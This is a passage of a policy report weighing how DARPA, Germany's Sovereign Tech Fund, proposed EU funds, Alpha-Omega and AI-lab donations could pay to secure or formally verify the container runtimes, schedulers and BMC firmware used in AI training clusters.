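The AI Cyber Challenge used prizes instead of ordinary research contracts. DARPA announced it in August 2023 and asked teams to build AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source code without human help. In the final, two years later, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. The finalists released their systems as open source, and OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security organisation, has worked to get them to maintainers.

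A contest like this is quick, and its tools could help the few people who maintain runc, but it funds repair rather than high assurance.

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds mathematical tools for proving that AI systems behave safely in uses such as running a power grid. Some of these tools might help to verify ordinary software, but the programme was not originally meant to harden the software of training clusters.

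### Could DARPA produce verified BMC firmware or a verified runtime?

Nevo wants DARPA to start a formal verification programme specifically for frontier AI systems, with techniques that organisations could use without their own experts. He also wants it to develop ways to replace insecure software components with verified ones. He does not name BMC firmware or container runtimes, but both would fit.

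DARPA has worked on data centre software before. Its Mission-oriented Resilient Clouds programme received about $81 million from fiscal year 2012 to 2015 to help cloud systems keep working under attack. In 2014 researchers on that programme got a minimal operating-system kernel into open-source and commercial hypervisors. Unlike SMACCMPilot, those hypervisors already had maintainers and users.

The main technical lesson of HACMS is to avoid verifying existing code. Fisher and colleagues found it easier to write a program and its proof together, because programmers can then choose designs that are easy to prove correct. They also advise verifying only the part that everything else depends on. A DARPA programme to verify OpenBMC or Slurm as it stands would go against both pieces of advice.

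BMC firmware is probably the best candidate. Like a drone's mission computer, a BMC takes commands over a network and controls physical equipment. The helicopter team first placed seL4 underneath the existing Linux system, then moved sensitive functions out of Linux and rewrote them. Engineers could do the same with OpenBMC, starting with the programs that check logins, control power and replace firmware. An intruder who took over the remaining Linux software could not then change the host's firmware. Someone would also have to write drivers for each BMC chip and adapt the result to many server boards, which is ordinary engineering that researchers have little reason to volunteer for.

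A verified runtime is harder. Proving runc correct would achieve little, because the Linux kernel beneath it enforces the isolation between containers. DARPA would need to fund a verified hypervisor and a runtime, such as Kata Containers, that could use it. The hypervisor could also be slow. Fisher and colleagues list a small verified hypervisor, mCertiKOS, that slowed most benchmarks by up to a factor of two, which would be very expensive in a $5 billion cluster. The verified kernel seL4 does much better, needing 227 processor cycles to pass a message compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same family. Neither figure comes from a host with many processor cores and AI chips that write directly to its memory.

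Verification research has progressed since HACMS. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University split KVM, Linux's hypervisor, into a small core and a larger, untrusted part. They verified the core for multiprocessor machines, and their changes slowed KVM modestly. A programme could start from that work, as HACMS started from seL4, and try to make it practical for training hosts.

HACMS is also relevant to cluster schedulers. Its aircraft team verified a model of the rules that determine which commands each ground station may give a drone. The rules for who may run what on a cluster are similar, though a scheduler has many more users and has to apply the rules even as machines fail.

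### The hand-over problem

DARPA easily passes the test of scale. The high budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware averages about $15 million a year, and HACMS received more than that in four of its six years. DARPA's total budget for this kind of security research was $255 million in fiscal year 2017. DARPA also does well on competence, since it employs specialists to run programmes and checks the results more thoroughly than most funders do, by paying attackers to test them.

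DARPA is also fairly neutral, since it does not sell chips or cloud services and has no reason to favour one company's products. A contractor might have such a reason, especially if DARPA needs a chip maker's help to access closed firmware. DARPA would therefore have to require both an open licence and software that works on rival hardware.

DARPA's funding does not last long enough. The agency has occasionally supported an industry for longer, as when it helped finance the chip consortium SEMATECH for most of a decade, but it does not normally pay people to maintain software. In the high budget, proof repairs and engineers for upkeep and adoption cost about $8 million a year for the three components together, and that cost would continue after the research contracts ended.

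DARPA's reach is also weak, because it cannot make AI companies or server makers install anything. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would begin to demand proofs of correctness, and that contractors would then use their new skills in civilian products. Without such demand, a company content with ordinary OpenBMC has little reason to switch.

A programme may also arrive late. If somebody proposed one in December 2026 and it followed TRACTOR's timetable, work would begin in mid-2029 and run in three 18-month phases until the end of 2033. AI could shorten the proof work. DARPA can also move faster, as it did with the AI Cyber Challenge, which took two years from announcement to final. It could begin with a small exploratory project, typically costing less than $1 million, while it prepares a larger one.

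The most likely maintainers are companies that already support related open-source projects. OpenBMC's corporate backers could maintain verified BMC firmware, and the companies behind Kata Containers could maintain a runtime, with a specialist firm such as Proofcraft repairing the proofs. These companies are more likely to accept code that their own engineers helped to write, as Boeing's engineers did for the helicopter. DARPA could therefore pay maintainers and server makers to join the research teams from the first phase, and release funding for the last phase only after someone has signed a contract to pay for upkeep.

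## Can public maintenance funds such as the Sovereign Tech Fund pay?

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays to keep existing open-source software secure and working, which DARPA usually doesn't do. Since October 2022 it has funded more than 60 projects around the world, including some that most training clusters rely on. But its whole budget for 2024 was €17 million, and parliament has to approve its funding each year. The European Union plans something larger, but nobody has yet set aside the money.

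### How the Sovereign Tech Fund works

The Sovereign Tech Fund is the main programme of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government set up in 2024 as a subsidiary of SPRIND, its agency for disruptive innovation. The Sovereign Tech Agency's other programmes help projects find and fix vulnerabilities, pay individual maintainers, and run competitions. The federal economics ministry has financed all of these programmes, including the fund.

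Applicants can live in any country, but the proposed work must cost more than €50,000. The Sovereign Tech Agency's application page, *Sovereign Tech Fund*, lists six criteria: how much other software depends on the project, whether important sectors such as energy or health care use it, whether the work lacks other funding, how society would benefit, whether the plan is realistic, and whether the applicants have the necessary skills and the support of the project's community. The fund does not pay for prototypes or for work that another public body has already financed.

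The first review takes up to ten weeks. Staff then spend up to eight weeks working out the details with applicants and consulting outside experts, and the contract takes up to eight more. Work can start about six months after somebody applies. Staff also look for neglected projects themselves.

Legally, the fund buys work instead of giving grants. *Funding open source* (2025), a case study from the European Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR), explains that the contracts fall under German procurement law and that the fund pays in stages as a project reaches agreed milestones. Contracts have no fixed maximum value. All the code must carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, so the German government gets no exclusive right to the code it pays for.

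### Budgets and delays

The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* give budgets of €11.5 million for 2023 and €17 million for 2024. Estimates for 2025 differ. In *More than funding*, published in November 2024, the German technology site heise expected €29 million in the next federal budget, but in June 2025 OSOR projected €17 million. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 and never passed its draft budget, which may explain the difference.

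In its first 12 months, the Sovereign Tech Fund made 40 investments worth €15.25 million. Groh and Krakenbürger report in *The Sovereign Tech Fund* that the fund had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies by November 2024. Applicants had asked for more than €114 million, nearly five times as much.

Germany held elections in February 2025, before parliament had approved that year's budget. The government had to run on a provisional budget, and the agency warned applicants that decisions could take several months longer than usual. OSOR put total spending at €24.6 million in June 2025. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, the fund invested only about €1 million in seven months, after more than €8 million in roughly the year before. Such a delay would especially hurt a team that repairs proofs, because its few specialists could easily find other jobs while they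 waited.

### Which parts of a training cluster has it paid for?

A copy of Wikipedia's article *Sovereign Tech Agency* lists some of the agency's contracts up to April 2025. At least seven of them paid for software that training clusters use or depend on.

| Project | Amount | Use in a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Prossimo, including rustls | €1.44 million | Encrypts connections using memory-safe code |
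| Yocto | €759,000 | Builds the Linux system inside OpenBMC |
| systemd | €455,000 | Starts and supervises programs on most Linux hosts |
| Reproducible builds | €353,000 | Lets outsiders check that a program matches its source code |
| OpenBLAS | €263,000 | Does matrix arithmetic on ordinary processors |
| WireGuard | €209,000 | Encrypts traffic between machines |
| OpenSSH | €200,000 | Lets administrators log in to machines remotely |

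These contracts total about €3.7 million, or 15% of what the fund had spent by June 2025. WireGuard has been part of the Linux kernel since 2020, according to BMWK (2022), the economics ministry's announcement of the first contracts.

The Sovereign Tech Fund's money for rustls, a Rust alternative to the encryption library OpenSSL, paid for more than repairs. Tarakiyee explains in *On Rust, Memory Safety, and Open Source Infrastructure* that the fund also pays for better testing of C and C++ code, because there is too much of it to disappear soon. The Yocto contract, for example, pays for better build tools and for feeding programs malformed input to find flaws. OpenBMC benefits when it uses Yocto to build its Linux system, but the contract does not cover OpenBMC's own login code, which had a critical flaw in 2026.

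### Would Slurm, runc or server firmware qualify?

The Sovereign Tech Agency designed its programmes to address underpaid maintenance, a problem that most training software doesn't have. *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship* reports that in the agency's 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers, one in three received no pay for their work and another 30% earned too little to live on. By contrast, NVIDIA employs Slurm's core team.

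Having rich users does not automatically rule Slurm out, because the fund considers whether important work lacks money. As far as is publicly known, NVIDIA is not paying anyone to verify the part of Slurm that controls who may run what. The fund might accept a proposal to verify it, though reviewers could reasonably answer that NVIDIA should pay.

Anyone applying for funding to work on Slurm would also have to belong to the project's community or have its support, which in practice probably means NVIDIA's support. The rule is sensible, since a proof would soon be out of date if the maintainers ignored it, but it would let NVIDIA block work it did not want.

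Server firmware is a better fit for these funds than Slurm. A few hundred thousand euros would substantially help the small European firms that work on coreboot for servers. runc also qualifies more easily, because only a handful of people maintain it and no single company controls it.

A verified core for OpenBMC would probably count as a prototype at first, so DARPA or a similar agency would have to build it. The Sovereign Tech Fund could then pay the people who maintain the code and repair the proof, as long as no other public body was financing the same work.

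### What do the evaluations show?

There is little evidence on results. The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) draws on interviews with people from six of the nine pilot projects, conducted by interviewers from outside the programme team. Each project had a six-month contract worth around €200,000. Taking part in the evaluation was voluntary, there was no comparison group, and the report appeared a month before the contracts were due to end.

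Most of the projects used the money to speed up urgent work. One set up an emergency rota covering every time zone. Interviewees liked being free to improve the internal structure of their software, because companies that hire them usually want specific features. They also valued programme managers who understood open source and did not tell them how to write their code.

None of the projects could charge their usual commercial rates, and some accepted 30% less. This could be a serious problem for high assurance, because verification experts are expensive and AI companies can outbid a public fund. A fund that pays below the market rate may find maintainers willing to work on their own projects, but it will struggle to hire anyone else.

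The evaluation did not measure whether the software became more secure. The Sovereign Tech Fund argues that uniform metrics can't capture success, partly because developers rarely know how many people use their software. That is a good reason not to rank projects by downloads, but an evaluator could still check how quickly a project releases fixes, or hire attackers to test the software before and after the work, as DARPA did with its aircraft.

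The agency has since helped to write a toolkit for measuring the effects of public funding, and OSOR reported in June 2025 that a wider evaluation was under way. The agency has also evaluated its fellowship, which paid six maintainers directly throughout 2025. One of them, hugovk, who works on the Python language, reports in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship* having proposed 901 code changes on GitHub that year, and lists the figure under "Arbitrary statistics". The count measures activity, but it leaves out some of the most useful maintenance, which consists of rejecting bad code.

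### The proposed EU fund and the Commission's strategy

In July 2025 Gates and colleagues proposed an EU Sovereign Tech Fund with at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, about three times the German fund's 2024 budget. The fund would pay for maintenance and security and map which open-source projects Europe depends on.

The study describes two ways to finance it. The EU could create a central fund by law and pay for it from the next seven-year budget, which would probably raise more money. Alternatively, member states could pool their own money with the EU's, and perhaps with industry contributions, which would need no new law and keep more of the German fund's flexibility.

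GitHub, which Microsoft owns, helped pay for the study, and one of its authors works there. GitHub, Red Hat, SUSE and Mercedes-Benz were among some 50 companies and other organisations that signed OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), asking for the fund to be a priority in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. These companies know the software well, but they would also benefit if taxpayers paid to maintain it.

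A consortium of EU member states is piloting a European fund with the German agency, according to Digital Government's *EDIC Digital Commons launches first projects* (2026), a news item from the Dutch government.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission set out plans for an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*. The instrument would support the upkeep and security of essential components and give Europe the ability to fork projects. With help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the Commission would also list the open-source software that is riskiest for Europe to depend on.

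The strategy sets out what the Commission intends to do and is not legally binding. The related procurement rules are in a separate legislative proposal. The strategy estimates that all its measures will need about €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years, but gives no figure for the maintenance instrument. That instrument would have to share the money with many other measures, including help for start-ups, training, and software for public offices. Most of the EU's share would probably come from the 2028–2034 budget, which member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on.

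Critics mostly say the sum is too small. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts it with the €264 billion the EU spends every year, mainly on proprietary IT. Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever* reports that the Centres for European Policy Network, a group of think tanks, also wants more.

€2 billion would go further than the comparison with €264 billion suggests, because maintaining shared code costs far less than buying IT for a whole continent. Spread evenly over the years it covers, the €2 billion comes to about 0.1% of that spending. But at $1.15 to the euro, the $77 million high budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware would use less than 4% of the €2 billion.

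FSFE has a stronger point when it says that the strategy lacks secure funding and concrete milestones. In *The EU Open Source Policy*, Muto notes that ministers and EU institutions have repeatedly endorsed open technologies since 2009, often with disappointing results. Muto chairs OpenForum Europe, which led the study for the EU fund. The OSI, which maintains the standard definition of open source, is more positive. It had also asked for a European fund and thinks the strategy addresses its requests.

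The EU has already funded open source through its Next Generation Internet programme, which has supported more than 1,700 projects with about €190 million since 2018, or roughly €110,000 each. NLnet, the foundation that helped bring coreboot to an AMD server board, has distributed part of this money. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) cite a Gartner study which found that 74% of the projects continued after their first grant and 32% secured renewed or additional funding. But the Commission concedes that its current open-source spending, which totals €800 million, lacks a focus on sustaining projects in the long term.

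One of the new measures of success could repeat this problem. The Commission plans to track the share of dependencies on its list that the maintenance instrument supports. By that measure, 100 contracts of €50,000 would score much higher than one €5 million contract to verify the core of a scheduler.

### Public money in the United States

The United States has no close equivalent to the German fund. The National Science Foundation, which mainly finances academic research, has offered up to $1.5 million over two years to make existing open-source projects more secure. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its proposal for one of these grants after reviewers had recommended funding it. The terms restricted diversity programmes throughout the organisation, even in work unrelated to the grant, and would have let the government take back money already spent.

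The Department of Homeland Security announced an $11 million project in 2024 to find out where critical infrastructure uses open-source software. Its results could help a funder choose which software to harden, but the project itself would not harden any.

In July 2026, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. Sharing this information can prevent duplicated work and warn operators sooner. But better reporting can also give maintainers more to do, and Gold Eagle relies on existing resources, with no new money to pay for their time.

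### Should Europeans pay for software that American and Chinese labs use?

Meta and Anthropic both use Slurm and could easily pay for its security. Chinese labs could also use the improvements for free.

The objection is particularly awkward for a sovereignty policy. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology companies, and it notes that three American companies have over 70% of the EU's cloud market. If Europe paid to harden BMC firmware, those companies could install it in their own data centres and save money they might otherwise have spent on hardening.

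But Europe is building large clusters too. The Commission counts 19 "AI Factories", publicly supported computing centres that are gradually opening. It also plans "AI Gigafactories", each with the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. At $50,000 a chip, one Gigafactory would cost about $3.75 billion, and the high budget would be about 2% of that. The Commission lists an open-source software stack for these sites among its priorities. Two of Europe's largest public supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany and LUMI in Finland, already use Slurm.

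These European machines are no less secure when an American lab installs the same code. If the benefits to Europe alone justify the cost of the work, refusing to pay because others would also benefit would leave Europe worse off.

Germany has already accepted this reasoning. Only three of the nine contractors in the fund's pilot round were in the EU, and three were in the United States. The pilot report argues that limiting the fund to one region would reduce its impact, because people all over the world develop the software that Europe needs.

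Europe would also gain some bargaining power. Engineers who had spent years hardening Slurm would know it well enough to maintain a separate version. NVIDIA would then have more reason to support other companies' chips in Slurm, since Slurm's users could realistically switch to that version.

The case for public funding depends largely on whether companies would have paid anyway. It is good for coreboot on servers and for a verified core that no company wants to finance alone, but poor for routine maintenance of Slurm. Where the fund can't tell whether companies would pay, it could offer to match what they contribute. The German fund was planning matching funding in 2023, and in 2025 it was exploring ways to bring in money from German industry.

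### How do public funds do on the five tests?

The German fund is too small to pay for all the work. Each year, the high budget would take almost four-fifths of what the fund had in 2024, and the low budget roughly a tenth. An EU fund with €50 million a year could afford the high budget, though it would still have to choose three components over hundreds of other projects.

Like DARPA, the fund commits money for too short a time, even though its whole purpose is maintenance. Its standard contracts last six months to two years, so five years of proof repairs would take at least three consecutive contracts. OSOR notes that a two-year agreement with the economics ministry gives the fund some continuity, but the money still depends on the annual budget. Funding from the EU's seven-year budget would be more secure.

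The fund has a good record of finding neglected projects and working with their maintainers. Judging a formal proof takes different skills, so the fund would have to find outside experts who could tell whether a specification leaves out a likely attack.

Public funds do best on neutrality. The German fund sells no chips or cloud services, and rivals can use the results on equal terms. Political aims could still affect its choices. A fund with "sovereign" in its name may come under pressure to favour European products, and the American grant terms show that a government can attach conditions unrelated to security.

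The Sovereign Tech Fund is well placed to improve upstream projects because it usually pays people the maintainers already trust. But it has no power over server makers, who could still take months to ship a fix to OpenBMC. The EU might do better with its own clusters, because it helps fund the AI Factories and could make that support conditional on their operators and suppliers using the hardened versions.

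## Can company grants through Alpha-Omega pay?

Alpha-Omega uses companies' donations to pay for security work on open-source projects that other people run, much as the Sovereign Tech Fund does with German taxes. Its backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ few of the developers who maintain training software. Alpha-Omega reports an annual budget of over $7 million, which would easily cover the low budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware. But it has so far spent most of its money on programming languages, web software and the registries from which developers download code.

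### The fund that followed Heartbleed

Companies had tried something similar before. On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL. OpenSSL was short of money, and its foundation had publicly asked for donations. Later that month, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. eWeek reported that the initiative asked each participating company for $100,000 a year for three years.

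The initiative soon raised $5.4 million, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. By February 2015 its backers included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, but Kerner (2015) put the total raised at only about $5.5 million, or $1.8 million a year.

A committee of members chose the projects, with advice from outside experts. The Linux Foundation's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Adds New Members* lists early recipients including the remote-login program OpenSSH, OpenSSL and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. The money paid for full-time developers, audits and test machines.

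In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into a new organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The initiative had faded by then, and the timing of the donations suggests why. Nearly all the money came in while Heartbleed was in the news, the pledges lasted three years, and no company had to renew. The initiative chose sensible projects, so the main lesson is that company funding may not last.

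### Who gives and who decides

Google and Microsoft founded Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, and Amazon joined later. "Alpha" grants go to selected projects and foundations, while "Omega" is a search for ways to find and fix flaws in thousands of projects at once.

The donors' staff make most of the decisions. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a leadership team of four: one employee each from Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and Michael Winser, who helped found the fund while at Google and has since left. The team had made all its significant decisions unanimously up to then.

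Projects can apply four times a year. Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* allows one month for applications, one for writing a work plan together, and one for the decision and payment. Money can therefore arrive in about half the time the German fund needs. Recipients report publicly every month, and further money depends on their progress, but the agreements contain few deadlines or specific outcomes. These loose terms suit an engineer who handles flaws as they turn up. A proof of correctness would need a stricter contract, because the payer has to agree to the specification before anyone can judge the proof.

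In 2024 Alpha-Omega made 20 grants to 15 organisations. They came to about $4.5 million, or $227,000 each on average.

| Use of the money in 2024 | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | A security engineer for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers |
| Package registries | $662,400 | Better handling of abandoned or deleted projects in Python's registry |
| Audits and fixes | $626,500 | Quick checks of thousands of Python packages |
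| Experiments | $400,000 | A memory-safe video decoder |

More than 91% of donations reached the recipients. In 2025 the fund invested $5.8 million in 14 projects, according to OpenSSF (2026).

OpenSSF is associated with Alpha-Omega and often confused with it, but works differently. Fees from its members, who numbered 117 in 2025, fund it, and it mostly produces courses, standards and security tools. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists board members from Apple, Google, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft, among others, but none from NVIDIA, OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025, OpenSSF's technical council gave $663,248 to 14 of its own initiatives, up from $100,000 for five in 2024. The 2025 grants averaged about $47,000, which could pay for a small audit of a scheduler but not for rewriting one.

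### What the grants bought before 2026

The staffing grants have the best record. Before Alpha-Omega paid for a security engineer, Node.js had no security working group. It has since doubled its security releases, according to Matteo Collina, who sits on its technical committee. Collina's project received the money, so his account is not an independent evaluation, but outsiders can check whether releases rose.

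A $137,500 grant to FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, paid for two audits. The French security firm Synacktiv examined FreeBSD's hypervisor and found flaws that could let an attacker in a virtual machine take over the host. The FreeBSD developers then fixed them. In 2023 Alpha-Omega had paid $127,000 for eight engineer-weeks of work on OpenSSL, or about $16,000 a week. The budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware assumes $330,000 for each audit, which would buy about 21 engineer-weeks at that rate.

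Alpha-Omega's attempt to work on thousands of projects at once went less well. It wanted the 10,000 most important open-source projects to be free of critical flaws. In 2024 its contractor OpenRefactory analysed more than 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Many maintainers of small projects already worked nights and weekends and did not want more work. Alpha-Omega's staff also concluded that open-source projects were "remarkably secure" and that most of their problems came from outdated dependencies.

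### The flood of AI-found flaws

That conclusion is now out of date. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, describes how AI models went from producing mostly worthless bug reports to producing more good ones than maintainers could handle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were low-quality AI output. By May, Linus Torvalds was calling the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL went from getting about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 by August.

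On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage the grants, whose stated purpose was to help maintainers sort and fix the growing number of AI-generated findings. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the seven donors belong to five corporate groups. AWS gave $2.5 million, which is what each group would have given if they had split the total equally.

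The grant fits the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, because several of the donors sell the models that find the flaws, and attackers can use such models too. But the money is for handling reports of flaws, so it is essentially a grant for repair. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux releases, also warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", because maintainers need people to help them process the reports.

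### Donations and credits from Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The launch partners include NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

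Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF received $2.5 million of the $4 million, and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, received the other $1.5 million, according to Zemlin (2026) in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The $2.5 million equals one-fifth of the March grant, so it may be Anthropic's share of that grant and not additional money. OpenAI has comparable programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, that use its models to help defenders.

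Credits can't pay maintainers, auditors or verification experts, and AI translation is only about 1% of the $77 million high budget. In principle, the $100 million in credits would cover the AI bill for about 600 rewrites the size of Bun's, but some of the credits will go to partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, which could buy their own. Credits would be more valuable if AI did most of the writing and repairing of proofs, which is a much larger budget item than translation.

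Another worry is that recipients will come to depend on the donor. Yoon observes in *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability* that credits tie security research to one company's platform and steer it towards subjects that interest the donor, such as automated patching. The results may then help the donor improve its models. Yoon does not think this is wrong in itself, but asks whether maintainers get a fair share of the value.

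Some members of the Apache Software Foundation had similar doubts, Rusackas reports in *Project Glasswing and the ASF*. They worried that taking part would harm Apache's reputation for neutrality, and they expected volunteers to have to handle thousands of findings they had not asked for. Rusackas still favours taking part, because AI companies will build these tools whether or not open-source projects use them.

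The dependence is limited for the software itself, since a patch that Claude wrote works just as well for a company that uses only OpenAI's models. Maintainers' habits and tools are harder to change, and a project that relied on free credits to repair its proofs would have to find money or another model when the credits ran out. It could at least switch models without having to trust the new one, because the same proof checker would reject a faulty proof from either.

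### Security Engineers in Residence

Alpha-Omega's largest response to the flood is to pay for Security Engineers in Residence, who check reports, help write fixes and handle emergencies for open-source projects. The organisation behind each group of projects hires the engineers. The programme began in May 2026 with six-month terms and has since been renewed for another six months. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP, Node.js, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel.

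| Measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26 | Actual count |
| Ecosystems | 11 | Actual count |
| Contacts with projects | About 2,500 | Projection for six months |
| Findings validated, triaged or fixed | About 7,300 | Projection for six months |
| Requests for help from maintainers | About 380 | Projection for six months |
| Guides, advisories and reusable workflows | About 570 | Projection for six months |

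Alpha-Omega extrapolated the four projections from what the engineers reported in two-week surveys, and nobody has audited them. The figure of 7,300 is about 11 findings per engineer per week, which is plausible. But it counts fixing a serious flaw the same as dismissing a bad report, so it is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years combined. The monthly rate therefore rose at least sixfold. Drupal's unpaid security team could hardly have handled that increase alone.

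Farriss, in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, explains that the Drupal Association used its grant to pay four people part-time, with one writing fixes, two reviewing them and one looking after the systems that distribute the code. It decided against hiring one full-time engineer because Drupal's rules do not let engineers approve their own fixes, and one person with AI tools would have produced fixes faster than volunteers could review them. The team had promised to resolve at least eight issues in six months and resolved ten in the first six weeks. It used AI tools from Anthropic, but to sort about 40,000 old security emails it built a system around open models that ran locally, which kept the contents private.

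The advisories show that the team could keep up, but not how many flaws are left. A training-software project with very few maintainers, such as runc, could face the same shortage of reviewers. A payer would do better to fund the existing maintainers' review time along with any new engineer, as the Drupal Association did.

### Has any of it reached a runtime, a scheduler or firmware?

Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients* has 24 entries for 2022 to 2025, but includes only one recipient from 2025. None of the entries is for a container runtime, cluster scheduler or firmware project. One $300,000 grant paid for reviews of 25 projects that the list does not name, so a small amount may have reached a project of one of these three kinds. The engineers in residence are not assigned to any such project either.

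Several grants came close.

| Work | Connection with a training cluster | Kind of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter compiler checks for the Linux kernel | Nearly every training host runs Linux | Prevents some memory errors |
| Support for Rust in the Linux kernel | New drivers can be memory-safe | Memory safety for new code |
| Analysis of Kubernetes's dependencies | Kubernetes includes their code | Repair |
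| Audit of Mbed TLS | Firmware often uses this encryption library | Repair |
| Audit of vLLM | It runs models, including during some kinds of training | Repair |

Alpha-Omega announced the Mbed TLS and vLLM audits on its blog in October 2026. Most of the other audits that year covered software less central to a cluster. Woeste (2026) lists reviews of four Python libraries, three of which mainly help programs fetch data from the web. Woeste's organisation, OSTIF, arranges many of Alpha-Omega's audits and also checks findings from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

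No grant on the list paid for a machine-checked proof, so none paid for high assurance. Prossimo, the memory-safety project behind rustls, did the strongest hardening. It received $1.31 million in 2023 and 2024, about 17% of the amounts on the list. The kernel's compiler checks also did more than fix bugs. They exposed many serious ones that nobody had noticed and now stop some mistakes before the code runs.

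Alpha-Omega's way of choosing projects explains much of this. The fund looks for work that can start at once, show results quickly and benefit as many users as possible. A proof for a scheduler takes a long time to produce and helps relatively few organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also employ many of the developers of containerd and Kubernetes, so they don't need a fund to pay for work on either.

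AI may make high assurance less necessary. If defenders run the best models over a program before attackers do, and the program has a limited number of flaws, they could eventually fix most of the flaws a criminal might find. That seems a reasonable hope for Drupal, but relying on it is much riskier for a cluster that has to withstand a major state, because the state may have a better private model or more patience, and new code keeps adding flaws.

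### Would Alpha-Omega pass the five tests?

The fund could afford to do more for training clusters than it does. The low budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware is $2.2 million a year, just under a third of Alpha-Omega's annual budget. The high budget, about $15 million a year, is more than twice the fund's annual budget. Its donors could easily pay that, since the whole $12.5 million grant is 0.25% of the price of one $5 billion cluster.

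Alpha-Omega has outlasted the Core Infrastructure Initiative's three-year pledges, and it often renews its grants. Node.js received money in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its host foundation was funded again in 2025. But the fund sees itself as a catalyst and wants recipients to find other money. For 2025, it aimed for a third of them to get security funding from at least one other source, and it admitted that recipients would need a long time to become able to fund their own security staff. Nobody has promised five years of donations, so a project that relied on them to maintain a proof would be taking a risk. Farriss, who has seen the programme from the inside, also wants lasting funding instead of one-off support.

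The fund is good at finding trusted people within a project and letting them work independently. Its leaders know software security well, but they have less of a track record in judging formal proofs and would probably need outside experts, as the German fund would.

Alpha-Omega is fairly neutral for a fund whose donors help run it. The donors compete, and every funded project must have a recognised open-source licence, so rivals can use the results. But the donors decide which projects get money, and a project that only their competitors depend on might wait a long time. NVIDIA is not a donor, so the fund has no obvious reason to favour NVIDIA's chips. It also has no influence over NVIDIA's staff, who would have to accept any changes to Slurm.

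The fund's reach depends on the software. An improvement to a package registry automatically protects everyone who downloads from it. A firmware improvement reaches a server only if the server's maker adopts and ships the new version. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could help, since they run huge data centres and can tell their suppliers what to install, but donating to Alpha-Omega does not commit them to using the work it funds. Runtimes are easier because operators can install new versions themselves. For about $1.7 million a year, Alpha-Omega could pay for the two engineers per component in the low budget, starting with runc and OpenBMC, and its donors could test the results in their own clusters.

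## Can AI labs and their suppliers pay jointly?

Alpha-Omega's donors give money without promising any for the next year, while companies in a consortium commit dues or engineers for a set period, vote on the work, and often see the results before outsiders do. AI labs and their suppliers joined several consortia in 2026, but as far as is publicly known, none of the new ones has paid to rewrite or verify a container runtime, a scheduler or BMC firmware.

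### How a consortium works

The Linux Foundation runs many consortia and has a standard form for them. Its membership agreement for the Confidential Computing Consortium describes a fund that raises, budgets and spends money on open-source projects under a governing board. The consortium supports software for processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, which is close to what a secure runtime needs.

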